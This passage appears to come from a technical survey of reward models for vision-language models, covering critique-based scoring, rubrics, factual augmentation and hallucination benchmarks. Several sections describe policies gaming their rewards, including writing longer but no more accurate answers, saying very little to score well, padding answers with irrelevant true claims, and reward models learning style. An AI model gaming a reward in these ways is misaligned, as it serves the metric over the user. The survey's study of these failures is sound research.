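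The expanded reasons look more useful, especially for long answers. The version trained on pairs alone got 4 of 10 long-answer prompts completely right, while the version with brief reasons got 8 and the version with expanded reasons got all 10. There was no such gain on multiple-choice or short-answer questions. This would make sense if reasons help most when a response has both strengths and flaws, as X and Y do, but ten prompts is a very small sample.

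The last row suggests that writing a good critique is harder than turning one into a score. However, a human who writes that a description is incorrect has nearly given the verdict already. Averaging the scores from several model-written critiques made performance worse, because the model occasionally wrote a wrong critique.

The training also didn't carry over well to VL-RewardBench, a set of labelled response pairs for testing multimodal reward models. On its hallucination pairs, Zhang and colleagues' model was right only 50.45% of the time, about the same as guessing.

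A reward model can also pick the right response for the wrong reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied text-only reward models that write a critique and then pick one of two responses. Across several models, 20 to 30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques. In one example, a model picks the better account of the French Revolution but calls both accounts factually correct, while the human critique points out historical errors in the worse one. Similarly, a reward model could prefer X to Y because X is shorter, without detecting the invented people.

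Their remedy is a reward that also checks the critique:

reward = 0 for a wrong choice

reward = 1 for a right choice, plus up to 1 more if the critique matches a person's

Another model compared the main points of the two critiques, which worked better than asking it directly whether a critique was sound. On 49 examples checked by people, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 92% of the time when comparing main points and 73% of the time without the human critique. Training with the extra reward also produced more accurate choices than rewarding the choice alone. Raters' written reasons are therefore useful even when nobody turns them into separate scores.

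### Letting the prompt set the weights

A fixed weight treats a request for a caption and a question about a chart alike. Chen and colleagues built a reward model that chooses different weights for each prompt. It has 21 possible qualities, including object location, counting and emotion. From the image and prompt, it picks the three most relevant and gives each an importance, u. It then scores the response on each quality:

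weight of a quality = e^u / (sum of e^u over the three chosen qualities)

reward = sum of weight × σ(score)

If the importances are 1, 0 and 0, for example, the weights are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The other 18 qualities count for nothing.

Three large multimodal models supplied the training labels. Chen and colleagues kept a pair only if all three agreed on the relevant qualities and on the better response, and if their choice matched the original label. That left 321,000 of 414,000 pairs. This filter removes noise but may also remove pairs in which one response is more faithful and the other more helpful, since judges are likely to disagree about those.

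To see which parts of the design helped, they trained several versions on the same 200,000 pairs:

| Version | Accuracy on VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 64.6% |
| 7 broad qualities | 67.1% |
| 21 qualities, without preference labels for each | 68.7% |
| 21 qualities, all used for every prompt | 69.8% |
| 21 qualities, three chosen for each prompt | 70.8% |

Replacing one score with 21 weighted scores brought the largest gain, about four points, even without a preference label for each. Separate preference labels for each quality added about two points, and choosing three qualities for each prompt added one.

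However, the 21 qualities don't separate faithfulness from helpfulness. Most of them describe the skill a prompt calls for, and hallucination isn't among them, although the paper's abstract gives it as an example. A response could score low on object location because it puts the armchair in the wrong place or because it leaves the armchair out.

The model also fixes the weights before taking the response into account. If a user asks what mood a photograph conveys, the model might choose emotion, scene and style as the qualities to judge. If the answer then mentioned a sofa that isn't in the photograph, none of those qualities would specifically cover the error. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, the full model was right 75.2% of the time, while Skywork-VL-Reward, which gives a single score, was right 79.8% of the time.

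Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Matters*, had the reward model write its own criteria for each prompt, then assess two responses against them and choose one. A set of criteria like this is called a rubric. To discourage rubrics that merely justify a choice already made, they passed each one to a second model, which also had to choose between the responses:

reward = ±1 for the first model's choice + ±1 for the second model's choice + 0.5 for the correct format

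Each ±1 is positive if the choice matches the human label. Adding the second model raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 72.2% to 75.2%. The gain was only 0.3 points on Multimodal RewardBench, and there was none on Zhang and colleagues' test, possibly because the second model sees the image and both responses as well as the rubric. If it can find the better response without the rubric, even a useless rubric is rewarded.

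### Essential and additional criteria

A rubric can also score responses directly. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, had several models write a checklist of criteria for each image and prompt. Each criterion is either essential or additional, and has a reference answer and a weight from 1 to 3. A multimodal judge scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the total is the weighted sum.

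The team used the totals to build preference pairs for DPO, with an extra rule for essential criteria. The chosen response had to meet all of them, with at most one met only in part. The rejected response had to fail at least one or meet at least two only in part. Training with this rule raised the model's score on the team's own benchmark from 59.5 to 61.0, while training without it lowered the score to 58.4.

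A separate test on diagrams, charts and reasoning questions compared selecting pairs by rubric with the simpler method of selecting them by whether the final answer was correct. Selecting by final answer lowered the average score from 81.1 to 75.8, while selecting by rubric raised it to 82.7. Evidently, a correct final answer isn't enough to make a response a good example. In Zhang and colleagues' poverty map example, the response gave the right answer but misread the shading.

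In a follow-up from the same company, Huawei, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, made the rubric score the reward itself. They point out that in a plain weighted sum, extra details can make up for a serious failure. Their rule prevents this:

reward = 0, if the response fails any essential criterion or meets two or more only in part

reward = sum of weight × score, otherwise

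This is a floor like the one used to choose X, but it applies to named requirements instead of a faithfulness score. Not every recent project uses a floor. *Genesis* (2026) scores multimodal reasoning on three qualities and still combines the scores in a weighted sum.

An invented rubric for the living room shows how much depends on the list of criteria:

| Criterion | Type | Weight | X | Y | Z |
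|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black dog on a wooden floor | essential | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Another dog on the television | essential | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Folded blanket on a red armchair | additional | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Chewed slipper | additional | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | | 6 | 8 | 0 |

The rubric handles omissions well. Z gets nothing, and X loses a point for the slipper. But Y gets full marks, because no criterion mentions people who aren't there. If the developer adds an essential criterion that the response must not describe anyone else in the room, Y drops to 0 and X scores highest.

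Yu, Wang and colleagues hide the photograph from their judge, so it can't fill this gap by checking the image. They do this because the judge might otherwise find the right answer in the image and credit a response that never states it. This precaution is sensible for questions with a known answer, and their method beat rewards for correct final answers by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 benchmarks. But those benchmarks mainly test mathematics, charts, documents and short factual questions, where invented details in long descriptions rarely arise.

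No rubric could list every object a model might invent in an open-ended description. A developer could instead check each claim against the image, as in *RLAIF-V*, and make passing that check an essential criterion.

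## Do models trained on these rewards hallucinate less and stay helpful?

In 2023, ordinary reinforcement learning made LLaVA-RLHF more helpful without making it hallucinate less. Sun and colleagues compared several versions of a 7-billion-parameter policy. On LLaVA-Bench, a test of general answer quality, GPT-4 rates each answer relative to one from a text-only GPT-4, which is set at 100. MMHal-Bench uses the 0-to-6 hallucination grades, and POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in an image.

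| Version | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 86.3 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| Ordinary, 7B reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| Ordinary, 13B reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| Factually augmented, 13B reward model | 94.1 | 2.1 | 81.5 |

The larger reward model raised the score on LLaVA-Bench by almost six points but did not raise it on MMHal-Bench, even though it received sharper images than the policy. Sun and colleagues attribute this to length, because the reward model often failed to detect hallucinations and the policy could raise its reward by writing longer answers that were no more accurate.

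Some of the gain on LLaVA-Bench may also come from length, since model judges can favour wordy answers, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge.

### Correct labels that a reward model can't learn from

The reward model started as a copy of a multimodal model, with the same kinds of weakness in reading images. Careful labels can't make up for this. Suppose a dataset contains many pairs of descriptions that differ only in whether there is a blanket or a cushion on an armchair, and raters label every pair correctly. If the reward model can't tell a blanket from a cushion, it has to use the same score gap, d = r(cushion) − r(blanket), for every image. If the cushion is real in 80% of the images, the average loss is

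−0.8 × log σ(d) − 0.2 × log σ(−d)

which is lowest at d = log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The reward model then prefers "cushion" for every armchair, including the one in the living room with the blanket. Every label was right, and yet the policy gets a reward for guessing what armchairs usually have on them. More labels of the same kind would only give a better estimate of the 80%.

Factually augmented RLHF, Sun and colleagues' solution, gives the reward model text that can settle such cases. For most prompts, this text is five human-written captions of the photograph. For questions from the A-OKVQA dataset, it is three written reasons for the correct answer. The reward model receives the text both when it learns from the raters' choices and when it scores the policy's responses, but the policy never receives it. If a caption mentions a blanket, the reward model can check the response against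 the caption instead of relying on the image.

The captions don't help with details they leave out. A developer who wanted to use this reward model for best-of-n sampling on a user's own photograph would also need someone to write captions for the photograph first.

The method also includes the two penalties from the previous section, one for wrong answers to questions with a known answer and one for length. Sun and colleagues tested the captions and both penalties only together, so their results don't show how much the captions contributed. The length penalty alone might have reduced hallucination, because shorter answers have fewer chances for errors. POPE is the score that fell, though one would expect the penalty for wrong answers to help there, since 10,000 of the training prompts were yes-or-no questions.

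The gain on MMHal-Bench is also small. The unrounded score after training was 2.05, so the average rose by 0.2 to 0.3 across 96 questions. Six to ten responses moving from grade 1 to grade 4 would produce that rise.

Sun and colleagues also used the reward model to filter the original training conversations, discarding between 30% and 70% of them. The LLaVA-Bench score rose from 81.0 to 81.8 at best, and hallucination hardly changed. They suggest that filtering gives a model good examples to copy but no negative feedback on its own hallucinations, and that the reward model may have been too weak to filter well.

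### Scoring well by saying little

A policy can also get a good hallucination score just by saying less. MMHal-Bench gives at least a 3 to any response without a hallucination. A policy that answered every question with as little detail as Z, whose only claim is "an animal indoors", would therefore average 3.0, higher than LLaVA-RLHF's 2.05 for the 7B version and 2.53 for the 13B version. The same policy would do very badly on LLaVA-Bench, so a developer needs both scores.

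Even a rising MMHal-Bench score doesn't have to mean fewer hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision, a 7B multimodal model, on their MM-RLHF comparisons. They used a form of DPO that gives more weight to pairs with a clear winner, by setting

β = β₀ × (1 + w × (1 − e^(−kδ)))

where δ is the gap between the reward model's two scores. The constants w and k control how far and how fast β rises above its starting value, β₀. The results before and after training were:

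| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild, all questions | 90.7 | 97.9 |
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild, detailed descriptions | 91.8 | 104.0 |
| MMHal-Bench, average grade | 3.22 | 4.08 |
| MMHal-Bench, responses with a hallucination | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Responses naming an absent object, on a separate test | 44.0% | 41.7% |

The average grade rose by 0.86, nearly three times the gain for LLaVA-RLHF. But the number of responses containing a hallucination was 37 out of 96 both before and after training, so the whole increase must come from responses becoming more informative.

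This is still a good result, because more detailed responses have more room for errors, and this model became much more informative without hallucinating in more of its responses. But it isn't evidence of a large drop in hallucination, even though the average grade alone would suggest one.

### True claims that don't answer the question

Text-only research has found another way to exploit a reward for accuracy. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B Llama model with a reward based on the share of its claims that web searches supported. They then tried adding a small reward for detail, or one for relevance. The trained model received the relevance reward when a model judge preferred its answer to the original model's.

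| Reward | Supported claims, share | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

With the accuracy reward alone, answers became more accurate and more detailed, but the judge rated them lower. Adding the reward for detail lowered the ratings further, because the policy padded its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney and then gave a long, correct account of immigration law.

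The relevance reward fixed most of this and lowered accuracy by less than two points, even though it was at most 0.1 while the accuracy reward could approach 1. Automatic judges made all of these measurements, because checking long answers by hand was too expensive.

A multimodal policy could do the same by answering a question about the dog's breed with an accurate description of the armchair. The usual penalties for hallucination and omission would not apply, because the description could be correct and complete.

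### A reward with no partial credit

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter reward for text. A response gets 1 if a checking model finds no contradictions between it and documents from the web, and 0 otherwise. Padding a response with true claims doesn't raise its reward or make up for a false claim.

The rule seems likely to encourage very short answers. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, 77% of answers with five claims would earn the reward, but only 21% of answers with 30 claims would. A reward equal to the share of true claims would average 0.95 in both cases.

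In practice, the strict reward did less damage than a graded one. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval uses a model judge to measure general answer quality.

| Training | False claims in long answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Graded reward | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 53.9 |

In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the claims the model dropped were mostly incorrect ones. On short factual questions where it could say that it didn't know, it did so 55% of the time. Its share of correct answers fell slightly, from about 20% to 18%, while its share of wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%.

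An empty answer contradicts nothing and earns a reward of 1, so the penalty for drifting from the starting model has to keep answers informative. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made the penalty too weak, the policy exploited the reward with overly short answers. They also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, which probably helped keep the scores stable.

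The rule would reward only Z in the living room example. A long image description has dozens of chances to lose the reward, so a developer using this method for images would have to rely heavily on the drift penalty or add a separate reward for helpfulness.

### How well reward models detect hallucinations in 2026

Sun and colleagues' main problem was a reward model that missed hallucinations. VL-RewardBench tests newer reward models on 1,247 labelled pairs of responses, of which 749 test hallucination, 181 cover general questions and 317 test reasoning. The results below come from *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), except the result for Chen and colleagues' model with 21 weighted qualities, which they reported themselves.

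| Reward model | General | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 45.0% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.2, used as a judge | 52.5% | 71.8% |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 84.7% | 62.5% |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 66.0% | 80.0% |
| Chen and colleagues' model | 71.3% | 75.2% |
| DT2IT-MRM | 63.0% | 91.3% |

The best reward model on general questions, IXC-2.5-Reward, is the second worst on hallucination. DT2IT-MRM is excellent on hallucination but moderate on general questions. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference because 60% of the pairs test hallucination. A developer who picked DT2IT-MRM for its overall accuracy of 83.5% would get a reward model whose choice doesn't match the label on more than a third of general questions.

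Published scores on this benchmark also need checking. Chen and colleagues list UnifiedReward at 76.2% on general questions, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran the released model and got 45.9%. They also found that the original test of another model, R1-Reward, had always put the better response first. The table leaves out BaseReward because its scores on the three parts imply an overall accuracy of 86.1%, but its reported overall accuracy is 82.2%.

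Overlap with training data can inflate scores too. Li and colleagues found that 326 of the benchmark's pairs also appear in the training data from *RLAIF-V*. Reward models fine-tuned on that data got 80% of the overlapping pairs right, compared with 60% to 64% for models that had never seen them. The fine-tuned models had no advantage on the remaining pairs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained on a cleaned version of the same data but removed samples that overlapped with the benchmarks.

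### Why MM-RLHF-Reward scores near 50%

Chen and colleagues' 2026 table gives MM-RLHF-Reward an overall accuracy of 50.15%, which is hard to reconcile with its developers' 2025 description of it as a rival to GPT-4o. The low score comes from Zhang and colleagues' own paper on MM-RLHF rather than from a new test. That paper reports the same figures for general questions and hallucination.

Their model scored 85% against GPT-4o's 74% on the 170 pairs from their own dataset. On VL-RewardBench, however, GPT-4o averaged 62.4% and beat their model on all three parts. Their model did better there than every open model they listed, but the best of those averaged only 45.7%, which is worse than guessing.

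A later experiment suggests that the training data is responsible. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained reward models that give a plain score, without a written critique, on equal numbers of pairs from different datasets:

| 50,000 training pairs from | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF | 51.2% | 75.7% | 94.7% |
| DT2IT-MRM | 75.9% | 78.0% | 77.1% |

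A reward model of a different design showed the same pattern when trained on MM-RLHF's pairs. The proposed explanation is that MM-RLHF took its responses from a fixed set of models, and the stronger ones won most of the comparisons. A reward model could then learn to recognise the stronger models' writing style instead of checking the image. That would work on MM-RLHF's own test, which compares the same models, but fail elsewhere. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since the two datasets also differ in their prompts and labellers. The score of 75.7% on Multimodal RewardBench shows that a reward model does learn something from MM-RLHF's labels that carries over to another test.

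### Removing style and order from the labels

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built their own pairs to avoid this problem. For each prompt, they had one of six models, chosen at random, write all the candidate responses, so that the better and worse responses would share a style. GPT-5.2 then scored the candidates side by side on six qualities, including accuracy, helpfulness and completeness, and took a weighted average of the scores. It also received a reference answer, because a judge that can't answer a question can't reliably grade answers to it.

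If all the candidates were good, they distorted the image and had the same model answer again, which usually gives a worse response in the same style. These responses resemble the flawed copies that MM-RLHF's raters wrote by hand, but their errors are ones a model actually makes. If all the candidates were bad, a stronger model used the reference answer to write a better response, which reintroduces some difference in style.

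A judge that reads several responses together may favour one because of its position in the list. GPT-5.2 therefore also scored each response alone, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept a pair only if both methods agreed on the winner. This filtering raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 75.6% to 77.7% and reduced the dataset from 405,000 pairs to 337,000.

They then used their reward model to clean five public datasets, including MM-RLHF. They kept the pairs whose labels matched its ranking and had other models vote on the rest. Adding the uncleaned public data lowered overall accuracy across three benchmarks from 79.4% to 75.5%, while adding the cleaned data raised it to 80.5%. Some of the labels they discarded or reversed may have been correct but hard for models to judge, and the benchmark results don't rule this out. The method also merges faithfulness and helpfulness into one score,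 so removing style bias doesn't separate the two.

### Choosing among a policy's own responses

A reward model can do well on a benchmark and still choose badly among responses from the policy it is meant to improve. Li and colleagues showed this in October 2026 with small scorers that use the internal states of a frozen multimodal model. They trained the scorers to rate a real caption above an edited copy, such as one that changed a red fence to blue. Two scorers trained on different subsets of the edits got 59.7% and 60.3% on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, but 72.0% and 78.4% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs.

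They then had two policies write 16 captions for each photograph and used a scorer to pick one. For comparison, they trained another scorer on pairs of the policies' own outputs, one right and one wrong. For captions, a simple program identified the wrong ones by checking whether they mentioned objects that weren't in the image. The last column averages the results over both policies and two sets of photographs.

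| How the caption was chosen | Accuracy on VL-RewardBench | Captions naming an absent object |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's default caption | – | 37.1% |
| Scorer trained on edited captions | 68% | 39.7% |
| Scorer trained on the policies' outputs | 62% | 32.1% |
| Best possible choice from the 16 | – | 7.7% |

The scorer with the higher benchmark accuracy picked captions slightly worse than the default, while the one with the lower accuracy cut hallucination by about five points. Li and colleagues' explanation is that the benchmark compares other models' responses, whose errors resemble deliberate edits, while best-of-n sampling requires finding the most truthful of 16 similar captions. The scorers trained on edits ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time, but that didn't help them choose between unedited captions.

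The five-point improvement is only about a sixth of what a perfect choice of captions would have achieved. The program that labelled the training captions also measured the result, and it counts only objects on a fixed list that a caption mentions but the image doesn't contain. The scorer could have lowered the count partly by choosing captions that mention fewer objects.

Benchmark accuracy isn't worthless as a guide, though. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had three reward models choose the best of four responses from Qwen2.5-VL. The LLaVA-in-the-Wild score rose from 87.3 to 88.7 with IXC-2.5-Reward, 90.5 with Skywork and 93.3 with DT2IT-MRM, the same order as their overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench. They also used each reward model to build preference pairs for training LLaVA-OneVision with DPO:

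| Reward model used for training | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 2.93 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 82.5 | 3.11 |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 80.6 | 3.04 |
| DT2IT-MRM | 84.6 | 3.18 |

All three reward models improved both scores, and DT2IT-MRM did best. IXC-2.5-Reward did slightly better than Skywork on MMHal-Bench, although it is 17.5 points worse on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs. The MMHal-Bench differences are small for a test of 96 questions, and the average grade can rise without any drop in hallucination, as it did for MM-RLHF.

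Li and colleagues' own DPO experiment is another reason for caution about before-and-after comparisons. They trained a 2B policy on pairs of its own responses. When a scorer picked the better response in each pair, the share of captions naming an absent object fell from 44.6% to 39.0%. When they labelled the pairs at random, it still fell to 41.2%, so more than half of the improvement appeared without any useful judgement about which response was better.
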